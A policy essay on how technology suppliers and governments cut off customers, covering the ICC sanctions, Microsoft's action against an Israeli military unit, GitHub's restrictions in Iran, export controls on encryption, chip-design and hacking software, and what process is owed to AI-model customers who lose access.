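On 18 August 2026 the US government imposed blocking sanctions on more people connected with the International Criminal Court (ICC). OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave Americans 30 days, until 17 September, to wind down their dealings with them. In September the court decided to stop using every IT system from companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), a Russian report. By 25 September it had stopped using Microsoft's software (Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, 2026).

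Two weeks later, on 9 October, the United States sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate against us" (Quell, 2026, *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*), and American companies got six months to end their business with it. But on the same day the Treasury issued a separate licence for telecommunications and enterprise software, listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). The licence has no end date and lets American IT firms go on supplying and maintaining the court's software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying a Dutch newspaper. By then, the threat of a cut-off had already led the court to leave Microsoft.

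### An Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit over its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and not because of anyone's nationality or a government order. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid that use anywhere in the world, and the company announced a review on 15 August.

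Smith described the review to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft examined its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. It did not look at the customer's files, because it promises customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then told the Israeli defence ministry that it was disabling specified subscriptions, and reviewed the decision with the ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

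Microsoft's partial cut-off of the Israeli military is about as close as a supplier has come to a proportionate response. Microsoft applied a published rule that covers every customer, and it stopped the services connected with the breach while leaving others in place. Critics still think it should have dropped far more of its Israeli military business. Microsoft also can't say how much of the surveillance it missed, because it never opened the customer's files.

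The weeks of review also helped the customer. The Guardian reported afterwards that the unit had moved its recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article. Advance warning is a courtesy to an honest refinery, but it gives a customer who has broken the rules time to move its data. Microsoft could do little to avoid giving that warning, since a newspaper had published the accusation before its review began.

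Microsoft president Brad Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources knew things that Microsoft could not see without breaking its privacy commitments. Anthropic could look for suspected misuse directly in the traffic it keeps, but that would intrude on customers' privacy in a way that Microsoft refused to.

### Programmers in Iran and Crimea

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, stores code for millions of programmers. In July 2019 users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, the Ukrainian region that Russia annexed in 2014, found they could no longer open their private projects or use paid accounts. GitHub left public projects open to them.

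American sanctions covered all three places. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company was doing no more than the law required, and that it restricted users based on where they lived and connected from, not their nationality. He said that, as GitHub understood the law, it wasn't allowed to warn anyone in advance. He suggested that owners of locked projects could make them public, which works for a hobbyist but not for a small firm whose code is its product.

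Friedman may have been right about the law as it stood, but the government can make exceptions. In the ICC case, the Treasury later gave 30 days' notice by issuing a licence that allowed a wind-down, which it had not done for Iranian programmers.

The restriction on Iran lasted about eighteen months. On 5 January 2021 Friedman announced that GitHub had obtained a Treasury licence to offer its full service there, free and paid, to individuals and companies. He said it had taken two years to show officials that access to GitHub served the American policy of promoting free speech and the free flow of information. The licence did not cover Crimea or Syria. A programmer in Tehran could hardly have obtained it alone, so the outcome depended on GitHub's willingness to pursue it for two years.

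### Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western software companies restricted sales before the law required it. Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia on 4 March, and a few days later Amazon's cloud business stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus. Sanctions already covered some Russian banks, officials and military buyers, but no general ban stopped an American company from selling accounting software to a Russian bakery chain. Both companies mostly kept serving existing customers.

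Legal bans on serving those customers came later. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and to companies in Russia, and gave suppliers until 20 March 2024 to finish existing contracts. In March 2024 Russian customers learned that Microsoft would close dozens of its cloud products to them. In June 2024 the US Treasury announced a similar ban on cloud services for such software, to start on 12 September.

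A Russian company that used Microsoft's cloud in early 2022 had about two years to find a replacement, with about three months after each law came out. The restrictions have no end date, and buyers who have had that long to switch may not come back even if they are lifted. The slow pace spared hospitals and shops a sudden failure, but it also gave larger companies time to arrange replacements, including some that Western governments would have liked to see left without service.

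### Why suppliers refuse too many customers

ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court (ICC) shortly before Washington sanctioned the court itself (CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026)). ProcoliX is European, and the sanctions then covered named people rather than the court. This is over-compliance, which means refusing more customers than the law requires, out of caution or to save money.

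Suppliers refuse more customers than the law requires because they are penalized for serving a forbidden customer but seldom for refusing a lawful one. In April 2023, Microsoft settled with two US agencies for a combined $3.3 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties*, 2023). Most of that sum was for more than 1,300 apparent sanctions violations involving Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia, which Microsoft had reported itself (Singh, *U.S., Microsoft reach settlement over tech firm's sanctions violations*).

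OFAC's release described how the violations got through. Microsoft's screening missed companies at least half owned by sanctioned people and blocked customers who had typed their names in Cyrillic or Chinese. It also didn't always recheck existing customers promptly when the sanctions list changed. The fine came to a little over $2,000 per violation, a trivial amount for Microsoft. But anyone who reads the release for guidance will learn to screen harder, and nobody publishes a release when a company wrongly turns away a customer with a Cyrillic name.

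A made-up example shows how strong the pull is. Suppose each customer brings a supplier $1,000 in profit, and serving a forbidden one costs it $100,000 in fines and lawyers. If *p* is the chance that a given customer is forbidden, serving that customer earns on average

1,000 − 100,000*p*

dollars, which is negative once *p* is above 1%. A supplier that thinks only of its profit will therefore refuse a whole group of customers when 2% of them are forbidden, and 98 of every 100 it refuses will have done nothing wrong. What they lose doesn't appear in the sum at all.

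Now suppose that refusing a lawful customer also costs the supplier $10,000, because the customer sues or a regulator objects. This adds an average of $10,000(1 − *p*) to the cost of refusing, so the supplier does better to refuse only when *p* is above 10%. Nayara's lawsuit, which came quickly, was a cost of this kind. A lab that is short of chips has less reason to take the risk of serving a customer, because the next one in the queue will pay for the same capacity. The $1,000 falls towards zero, and so does the risk the lab will tolerate.

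The EU's blocking statute is meant to add such a penalty by forbidding European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option" for protecting the ICC, according to Quell. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission in November to activate it for the court before an American licence expires. A company like ProcoliX would then face a penalty whether it served the court or cut it off, which would be fairer to the court but harder on the company. The statute would do little for a customer of an American lab, because the lab will fear the US Commerce Department more than the EU.

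Economists have measured this sort of retreat mostly in banking, where supervisors fine banks heavily for handling dirty money. In a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar found that the number of correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of the payments rose. The banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on money laundering.

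In a 2016 paper, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used SWIFT payment records to study what happens when the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, puts a country on its "grey list". The listing doesn't forbid payments to the country, but the number of payments arriving from abroad fell by up to 10%.

Both results show that a warning about a country is enough to make banks withdraw from it. They are imprecise measures of over-compliance, since some of the lost customers were presumably criminals and some banks left small markets because those markets were unprofitable. Similarly, a lab that reads in the newspaper that officials suspect one South Korean company may well treat the next South Korean applicant more warily, even if no rule requires it.

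Anthropic also over-complied in June, when it shut out Americans along with everyone else. Unusually, the lawful customers it turned away therefore included people represented by lobbyists and members of Congress.

### Scope, warning and return

| Case | Who decided | Ground | What the customer lost | Warning | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, on its reading of EU sanctions | Ownership | Email, Teams and access to its own data | None, according to Nayara | Back by 30 July, two days after the court issued notice |
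| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US government; who disconnected him is in dispute | A named person | One mailbox | Talks from February | The court dropped Microsoft in 2026 |
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Microsoft, under its own terms | Use | Specified storage and AI subscriptions | A public review for about six weeks | Microsoft has announced no return |
| GitHub, 2019 | GitHub, on its reading of US sanctions | Place | Private projects and paid accounts | None | Iran back in January 2021 |
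| Russia, from 2022 | The companies, then the EU and US | Place | New sales, then business software | Two years in practice | Still in force |

Suppliers gave customers time when they were acting on their own judgment or when a government had written a wind-down period into its rules. They gave none when they thought a law already bound them. The customers with the least warning were programmers living in Iran or Crimea and a refinery that served millions of Indian drivers. A military unit suspected of mass surveillance had weeks, and companies in a country at war had years.

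Access came back fastest where the supplier had acted on its own reading of the law and the customer could sue at home. Microsoft could restore Nayara's access without anyone's permission, while GitHub needed a licence. The June order also left the supplier unable to restore access on its own, but it ended much sooner than GitHub's restriction, probably because a large American company was losing money on it every day.

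These five cases can't prove a pattern. People remember them because customers complained loudly or the politics were dramatic, and suppliers must have closed many other accounts that nobody wrote about.

### How a model differs from a mailbox

Nayara's complaint about its own data would make much less sense from an AI model's customer. A mailbox holds years of correspondence that exists nowhere else, but the Lisbon bank has its code and the model's answers on its own machines, so it has little to get back. Some customers, though, upload documents to the lab's platform, set up agents there, or pay for a version of a model trained on their own examples, and they could lose all of these.

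Customers quickly come to depend on a model. The June shutdown came only three days after Fable 5's launch, yet it interrupted developers' long-running jobs. An agent that stops halfway through rewriting a bank's payment system may leave the programmers with a mix of old and new code.

AI models are also less interchangeable than email services. Email works the same way from any provider, so Nayara's staff could still write to their suppliers from a Rediff address. Two AI models will respond differently to the same instructions, which is why a bank has to validate a new one before using it. For most customers of a model, a month's notice or continued use of an older model from the same lab would therefore help more than a chance to download their files.

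Cutting off access to a model also takes more away from someone who is misusing it than cutting off cloud storage does. The Israeli unit could move its recordings to another data centre and go on listening, but a hacker banned by a lab can't take the model with him.

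## What do controls on encryption, chip-design and hacking software show?

The US government has tried several times to keep American software from foreign armies and spies while letting ordinary foreign customers use it. Encryption, chip-design tools and hacking tools are all dual-use software, with both civil and military uses. Customers mostly ran these products on their own machines, whereas a hosted model stays on the provider's servers. That difference limits how much AI labs can learn from the old controls.

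### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law treated it as a weapon, and the State Department licensed its export. Software companies could sell strong encryption at home but had to shorten the keys for most foreign customers. People called the weakened versions "export-grade".

A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Taking 20 bits off a key therefore makes a message about a million times faster to break, which cuts a thousand years of work to about eight hours. The short keys helped American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages, but they also helped anyone else with enough computers.

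Foreigners could easily find substitutes because the mathematics of encryption was public. In Australia, Eric Young wrote SSLeay, a free encryption library that supported full-length keys, and programmers in other countries could download it. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and they probably were. But nobody can count lost sales, and companies that wanted the rules gone had a reason to overestimate them.

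The best-known legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley. In June 1992 he sent the State Department the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He wanted to discuss it at conferences and in classrooms. *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that the rules required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish.

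In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code was speech and that the arms rules unlawfully restrained Bernstein from publishing his. That December, President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, according to a 1999 opinion in the case by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court also sided with Bernstein, but it withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules substantially, and the opinion never became binding.

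Even if the opinion had stood, Anthropic would have struggled to use it against the June order. Bernstein wanted to publish code he had written for other people to read, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells its models' answers. A lab that wanted to publish its weights would have a case closer to Bernstein's, although people don't write weights or read them as his colleagues would have read his code.

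After the United States relaxed its controls in 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad. Today a seller can export most encryption products to both governments and private customers once either the seller or BIS has classified the product, according to the law firm Akin Gump.

Many browsers and servers still supported weak, export-grade encryption in 2015, after the rules that had required it were gone. That year, researchers disclosed two flaws, called FREAK and Logjam. An attacker who could tamper with a connection could force it to use export-grade keys and then break them, whether the users were American or foreign.

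A lab that gave foreigners a weaker model could later delete it from its own servers, so the model wouldn't leave this kind of flaw behind. But the code it had checked would still be in use. If the Lisbon bank has to check its payment software with a weaker model, it may miss flaws that the stronger one would have found, and American banks that exchange payments with it would share some of the risk.

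### Chip-design software

Engineers design modern chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which helps them lay out billions of transistors and check the design before a factory makes it. Three companies dominate the market: Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Siemens EDA, the American subsidiary of a German group.

On 23 May 2025, BIS wrote to Cadence and Siemens. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, after announcing its quarterly results, and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). According to Cadence's filing, quoted by TipRanks, the company now needed a licence to supply its design software and technology if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere.

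These were "is informed" letters, like the one Anthropic received a year later. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis considered it new for BIS to treat the whole of China, rather than particular buyers, as an unacceptable risk (*BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, 2025). In April 2025 BIS had also used a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chips without a licence to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. By June 2026 the agency was requiring licences for every foreigner.

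The restrictions in the 2025 letters depended more on a customer's location than on its ownership. A Chinese-owned chip designer in Lisbon could apparently keep buying from Cadence if it had no military role and kept its Chinese offices out of the deal. The letters also bound only the companies that received them, so customers in China could still buy from smaller suppliers such as Japan's Zuken. According to a Reuters report that Nenni posted on a semiconductor forum, officials planned to consider licence requests case by case, so the letters weren't an outright ban.

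Chinese engineers could keep working because, according to Kirkland & Ellis, software already installed in China was unaffected. Vendors could no longer supply updates, patches or other services, however, and TechNode (2025) reported that customers also had limited access to the support websites. A customer whose contract was about to end might have faced delays, but one that had just renewed had time to make other plans.

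BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, effective immediately, according to Synopsys. Siemens announced the next day that it had restored full access (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). Synopsys expected to need up to three working days to restore access.

BIS had said it sent the letters because the Chinese military might use the software, but it lifted them because of a trade deal. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons makers need, and Washington had answered with curbs on design software, ethane and jet engines. A CNN report carried by KVIA, an American television station, describes a deal in which each side would lift its restrictions. A source familiar with discussions inside the government said that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate", according to Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce*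 (2025).

The military risk probably didn't fall sharply in 40 days. Officials may have thought the risk was real but the rare earths were more important, but customers could not have guessed from the letters what would end the restriction. The bargaining seems to have worked, though nobody can say how much the software restriction contributed, because the United States used several restrictions at once.

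| | Chip-design letters, 2025 | Order to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Three competing suppliers | One supplier |
| Who needed a licence | Customers in China and Chinese military users anywhere | Every foreigner anywhere |
| Notice | None | None |
| What customers kept | Installed copies, without updates | Other Anthropic models |
| Length | 40 days, or 34 for Synopsys | 18 days |
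| What ended it | A trade deal | Talks over Anthropic's security commitments |

The 2025 letters hurt Synopsys even after they were withdrawn. In September its shares fell nearly 35% in a day after it reported disappointing revenue for the quarter that ended on 31 July, according to Reuters (2025). Its chief executive blamed the export restrictions and problems at a large customer that makes chips, and it isn't clear how much each contributed.

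### Why China still buys American design tools

Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. On 29 May, shares in Primarius Technologies and Semitronix each rose 20%, and those in Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, rose 14.7%, according to Yicai's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. Empyrean and Semitronix lost part of their gains the next day.

Chinese chip-design software is a long way behind. Reinsch and Junusova (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, report that Chinese companies in this field spend about $270 million a year on research, against about $4.6 billion for the industry worldwide. Their products cover about 70% of the types of tool an engineer needs. Empyrean, one of these companies, claims to support advanced chips, but according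 to TechNode it covers only part of the design process for them. Experts cited in the paper think China will need at least another decade to make leading tools.

TechNode puts the three big chip-design software suppliers' share of Chinese sales at about 80% in 2025, down from over 90% about six years earlier. Other estimates are nearer 70%, so the figures are rough. If their share kept falling by about two percentage points a year, the three would still have about half the Chinese market in 2040. Open-weight AI models, by contrast, have been matching closed ones within months. The same kind of letter can therefore leave a chip designer without a replacement for years, but an AI customer without one for only months.

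Cut-offs may also speed up the development of substitutes. A design tool improves when working engineers find its bugs, and they have little reason to try a worse tool while they can buy a better one. TechNode argued that restrictions would therefore help China's toolmakers while hurting its chip designers. Empyrean is still trying to catch up, and in November 2026 it was making acquisitions to add the types of tool it lacked, according to *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026). The Chinese government has funded this effort for decades, so the six weeks of restrictions in 2025 can explain only a little of it.

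Reinsch and Junusova argue that controls push China to do without American technology, which weakens American leadership. Their sponsors include a chip-equipment maker and a trade group for design-software companies, both of which would like to sell more to China. But Reinsch and Junusova rank Chinese substitutes as a smaller threat to American economic security than labour shortages and poor enforcement, which isn't the order these sponsors would choose.

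Enforcement is difficult because the software can be copied and moved across borders. Some Chinese start-ups have used hacked copies of American tools, according to the compliance-data firm Kharon. Huawei, which Washington began restricting in 2019, already had ten-year licences for many of its tools, so its chip-design arm could keep using them, though without updates or technical support.

An earlier, much narrower control took effect in August 2022, when the United States required licences for exports to about 150 countries, including China, but only for software that could design the newest type of transistor. Suppliers made versions without that feature and kept selling the rest of their software. They complained that BIS hadn't defined the restricted software clearly, but their ordinary customers lost very little. Anthropic's classifiers similarly remove a few dangerous abilities from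 a product that most people use for other things.

### Hacking software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of the same arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to steal data or take control. The new controls covered the systems that attackers use to deliver and direct this software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

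When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments. Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the main objections:

- The rule was too broad and described the targeted products inaccurately.
- It would require licences for a great deal of legitimate security work.
- Its control on technical knowledge "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

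For example, a researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to send the company a full explanation. The rule could have delayed the repair without hindering attackers, who don't apply for licences.

The government dropped the proposal and renegotiated the wording with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. The members narrowed it to tools for "command and control" and excluded technical knowledge exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack, as well as basic software updates. BIS published its new rule in October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, more than eight years after the original agreement.

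BIS was slow, but by asking for comments, which the law didn't require, it learned something it could not easily have found out by itself. Security experts also objected in June 2026, but Lutnick had already sent his letter.

### The exception for trusted users

The 2021 rule requires a licence to export the controlled hacking tools, but an exception exempts most customers. The exception's current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, sorts customers by country, type of user and what the seller knows about their plans.

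The strictest category covers a few countries under near-total American restrictions, such as Cuba and Iran, where nobody qualifies for the exception. Government users in a longer list of countries are also mostly excluded, though police and computer-emergency teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan can qualify in some cases. Private users lose the exception only if their country raises national-security concerns or is under an arms embargo, as China and Russia do. Even there, BIS favours banks, insurers, civilian health institutions and subsidiaries of American companies. But no customer qualifies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission.

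| Customer for a controlled hacking tool | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| The Lisbon bank | Yes |
| The Lisbon bank's branch in Shanghai | Yes, because it is a bank |
| A state-owned bank in Shanghai | Yes, because banks don't count as government users |
| A private software company in Shanghai | Only for reporting flaws or responding to attacks |
| A Chinese ministry | No |
| A Chinese engineer at a private security firm in California | Yes, unless she is acting for a foreign government |
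| Anyone the seller knows is planning a break-in | No |

Other rules, such as the Entity List, can still block some of these customers. But the results are very different from Anthropic's ownership rule, which would exclude the state-owned bank from every Claude model, and from the June order, which barred both the engineer in California and the bank in Lisbon. If Lutnick's letter had included an exception like this one, Anthropic could probably have kept serving the Lisbon bank, ENISA and most foreign members of Project Glasswing.

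The exception also has an ownership test, but only to decide who counts as a government. A power company or an airport in a listed country counts if the state holds at least 25% of the votes or can appoint most of the board. That threshold is stricter than the Treasury's 50%, but it applies to a much smaller group. BIS made its definition of a government user more specific in 2022 after sellers commented on the first version.

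BIS expected the rule to cost sellers very little. It estimated that about 1,870 shipments a year would qualify for the exception and that 170, or 8% of the total, would need a licence. At just under half an hour per application, it expected the paperwork to take 84 hours a year and cost $2,520. That estimate leaves out the time sellers spend working out whether the exception applies, which may take a lawyer much longer than filling in the form. A small security firm might refuse a lawful customer in Vietnam rather than pay for legal advice.

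Attackers can also avoid the rule by using free tools, because the export regulations don't cover published software. The rule makes more sense as a limit on companies that sell polished surveillance products to governments, which is how the Bureau of Industry and Security presented it in *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021).

### Copies and services

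A company that sells a copy of its software to the wrong customer can't get it back, so it has to do most of its checking before the sale. A lab can close an account whenever it discovers a mistake, which gives it less reason to turn away doubtful customers.

Suppose that serving an honest customer does 1 unit of good, and that giving a copy to a dishonest one does 99 units of harm over the years he uses it. If *p* is the chance that an applicant is dishonest, selling the copy does more good than harm only if

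1 − *p* > 99*p*

so *p* has to be below 1%. Now suppose that a lab hosts the software and catches dishonest customers early enough to prevent 95% of the harm. The 99 falls to about 5, and the lab can accept applicants as long as *p* is below about 17%.

This works for misuse that takes time, such as distilling a model through thousands of requests, but not when the first answer does most of the damage. A lab can't take back working attack code, just as Cadence can't take back a copy of its design software. Rules that require checks before access therefore suit Mythos 5, which will write such code for vetted customers, better than they suit Fable 5.

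A host also knows more about its customers than a software seller does. Someone who sells a hacking tool sees an order form and perhaps a website, but Anthropic keeps thirty days of its strongest models' traffic. If officials applied ACE's test of what a seller "has reason to know" to a hosted model, the lab could be responsible for warning signs anywhere in those records. That would catch more misuse, but it would push labs to read more of what their customers write and to close accounts on weaker suspicions.

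The Lisbon bank is worse off than a customer for chip-design software in one important way, because it can't stockpile access to Fable 5. A Chinese chip designer could keep using the copy of the software it already had during the six weeks of controls in 2025, and Huawei had prepared to go years without new licences.

Officials could copy the milder effect of the 2025 letters by letting existing customers keep their current model but barring them from newer ones. In June, that would have made little sense to officials who thought Fable 5 itself was dangerous. It makes much more sense if officials are worried about the next model, and it would give customers time to find another supplier.

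A cut-off that takes officials so little effort is also easier to order and to reverse. BIS could not have removed Cadence's software from Chinese computers, so it could only make the software go out of date. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS tightened the rules on a later step in November 2026, making it harder for chip factories to accept designs from companies BIS hasn't approved. The government can cut off access to a hosted model by sending the lab one letter, without regulating a later step.

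Officials can't easily borrow a definition of the product from the older controls. The Wassenaar members took four years to define hacking tools without also covering the work of people who repair software, even though a hacking tool does only a few things. Fable 5 checks code for a bank, answers biology questions and can sometimes write an attack. Officials writing a rule for models with strong hacking abilities would have to specify how strong, on which test and with which safeguards switched on, and then update the rule as the models improved.

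## What is owed to a customer who is cut off?

A lab can close or reopen an account in seconds, so a wrongful cut-off is easy to reverse once somebody notices the mistake. Suppose Anthropic closes the Lisbon bank's account because its night-time code checks look like the work of users in Asia. The bank could clear this up in one email if Anthropic told it what the suspicion was and read the reply before the bank had moved to another model.

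Nobody has to sell the bank Fable 5, since labs may choose their customers and governments may refuse to let technology leave the country. But the bank should be heard, because it arranged its work around a service the lab offered and knows things about itself that neither the lab nor the government knows. Hearing it out also benefits the lab, which loses a paying customer if the decision is wrong.

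### The parts of a fair process

The bank first needs notice, or its programmers will look for a bug in their own software. It also needs reasons specific enough to answer. If the lab says only that the bank broke its terms, the bank has nothing to respond to, but if the lab says the traffic suggests users in an unsupported country, the bank can send its server schedule. Seeing the evidence matters most in cases about who owns the bank, because the lab may be relying on an old share register that the bank could correct in a day.

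A wind-down period protects people who never dealt with the lab, such as depositors whose bank is halfway through rewriting its payment system using the model. Customers who abuse the model would value that time even more, so of everything a lab might owe the customers it cuts off, this is the hardest to give to all of them.

Someone who didn't make the decision to cut off a customer should review it. Staff who close accounts probably hear far more about the attackers they missed than about the honest customers they cut off, and few people like reversing their own decisions.

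A deadline matters more for AI models than for most products because models go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks later. A thirty-day review would have lasted more than a third of the time that Fable 5 was the company's newest public model.

If the bank wins, the lab should restore its access, refund it for whatever it couldn't use, and correct anything it told others about the bank. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the US government, so a mistaken suspicion could stay in official files long after the account reopens.

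### What older regimes give the people they exclude

A company on the US Entity List can ask to be removed by writing, in English, to the committee that runs the list and giving its reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows 30 days for the answer, but that period starts only after an internal review of no fixed length. The committee's members can also postpone the vote if they all agree. The restrictions stay in force throughout.

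Listed companies often wait far longer than 30 days. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) gives the example of Hefei Bitland, a Chinese technology company that was on the list from July 2020 to October 2024. Three other companies spent about three years on it. These periods include any time before the companies asked to be removed. Still, if an AI lab kept up the pace of releases between Fable 5 and 5.1, a customer cut off for as long as Hefei Bitland would miss about eighteen models.

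The voting rules make it easier to add a company to the list than to remove one. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removal needs a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it. A department that loses the vote can take the matter to a higher committee, but for the company the decision is final.

Companies also learn little from other companies' successful removals. When Hefei Bitland came off the list, the official notice attributed the removal to information that BIS had received and to the committee's review. Moloney wants the committee to explain each listing with facts, cite the part of the statute it relies on and publish a yearly report. She would also replace the 30-day promise with a more realistic one, but that wouldn't help a customer that needs an answer within weeks.

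Anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list can ask OFAC to reconsider, either by disputing the facts or by offering to change whatever led to the listing, for example by removing a director or selling a stake. OFAC has no deadline for answering. A lab with an ownership test could offer a similar process. It could tell a games studio in Lisbon that is 60% Chinese-owned exactly how far its parent would have to reduce its stake, and which board rights it would have to give up, for the studio to get its account back.

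The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did much to shape the EU's rules. In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed him as a suspected associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without showing him any evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the freeze as it applied to him, because he had had no chance to answer the case against him and no effective review by a court. The judges accepted that the EU couldn't warn him beforehand, since he might have moved his money, but held that it had to give him its reasons as soon as possible afterwards.

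Kadi's victory didn't free his money. The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure, and the European Commission sent him a summary of reasons and kept him on the list. He won again in 2010, the UN removed him from its list in 2012, and the Court of Justice upheld his second victory in 2013. The 2013 judgment requires at least one of the stated reasons to have a solid factual basis. The Kadi cases are the best precedent for an urgent cut-off because they allow authorities to act without warning but still require them to give reasons. They also show that a right to reasons can be of little use if nobody has to act quickly on the person's reply.

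The EU's regulation on online platforms and business users, which has applied since July 2020, is much closer to the business of a software company. It requires platforms to give a business written reasons when they restrict or suspend its account, and 30 days' notice before they end the service. Platforms can skip the 30 days if the law requires them to stop sooner, or if the business has repeatedly broken the terms. Larger platforms must also run a complaints system.

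This regulation probably doesn't cover the Lisbon bank's use of a model. It applies to services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores, and the bank is only buying a tool for itself. A lab that runs a store where outside developers offer their own AI applications to the public might fall under it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. For AI customers, the regulation is mainly useful as evidence that large technology companies can operate under a 30-day rule.

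| Regime | Reasons | Who reviews | Deadline | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | A short published entry | The committee that makes the listings | 30 days to vote, unless members agree to postpone | Very narrow claims only |
| Appeal against other BIS actions | In writing, with the decision on the appeal | The head of BIS or an official he chooses | "A reasonable time" | Very narrow claims only |
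| Treasury sanctions list | A published summary | OFAC | None | Ordinary review, with great deference |
| EU sanctions since Kadi | A statement to the listed person | The governments that listed them, then EU judges | Regular reviews, but lawsuits can take years | Judges check the factual basis |
| EU platform regulation | In writing, 30 days before the service ends | The platform's complaints staff, then a mediator | A reasonable time | Ordinary national courts |

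### How little American courts will hear

People who think a US agency has treated them unlawfully usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge decide whether the agency acted arbitrarily. Congress exempted export controls from that part of the act and from its rules on public comment and hearings (50 U.S.C. § 4821), so a judge can't strike down a BIS decision merely for being unreasonable. The export control statute does require some consultation of its own.

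The main claim left to a customer is that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard that is to prove. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. BIS listed it in 2020 for using forced labour, which Changji denies. Changji argued that the statute let BIS list companies over weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not over human rights. The appeals court refused to suspend the listing. It repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a long shot. The challenger has to show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory command in the statute.

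This test would exclude some of the best arguments against the June order. The argument that using a hosted model isn't a "release" of technology relies heavily on BIS's own regulations, and the judges doubted that a court could hear this kind of claim about an agency breaking its own rules. The complaint that Lutnick skipped the interagency process and public comment has a better chance, because Congress wrote those steps into the statute. The government could answer that the regulation on military intelligence justified the letter by itself. It could also cite a clause that lets the Commerce Secretary take any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit. The D.C. Circuit read that clause broadly in Changji's case.

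Moloney thinks courts may now examine BIS more closely, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. She still expects BIS to win most cases. Her caution seems right, and the ruling may matter even less than she expects, because the Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress exempted export controls.

Constitutional claims also survive, but mostly for Americans. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had a right to see the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, and a right to reply. A foreign customer with no American property or offices, such as a bank in Lisbon, generally can't claim the constitutional right to a fair hearing. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, was a Californian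 company.

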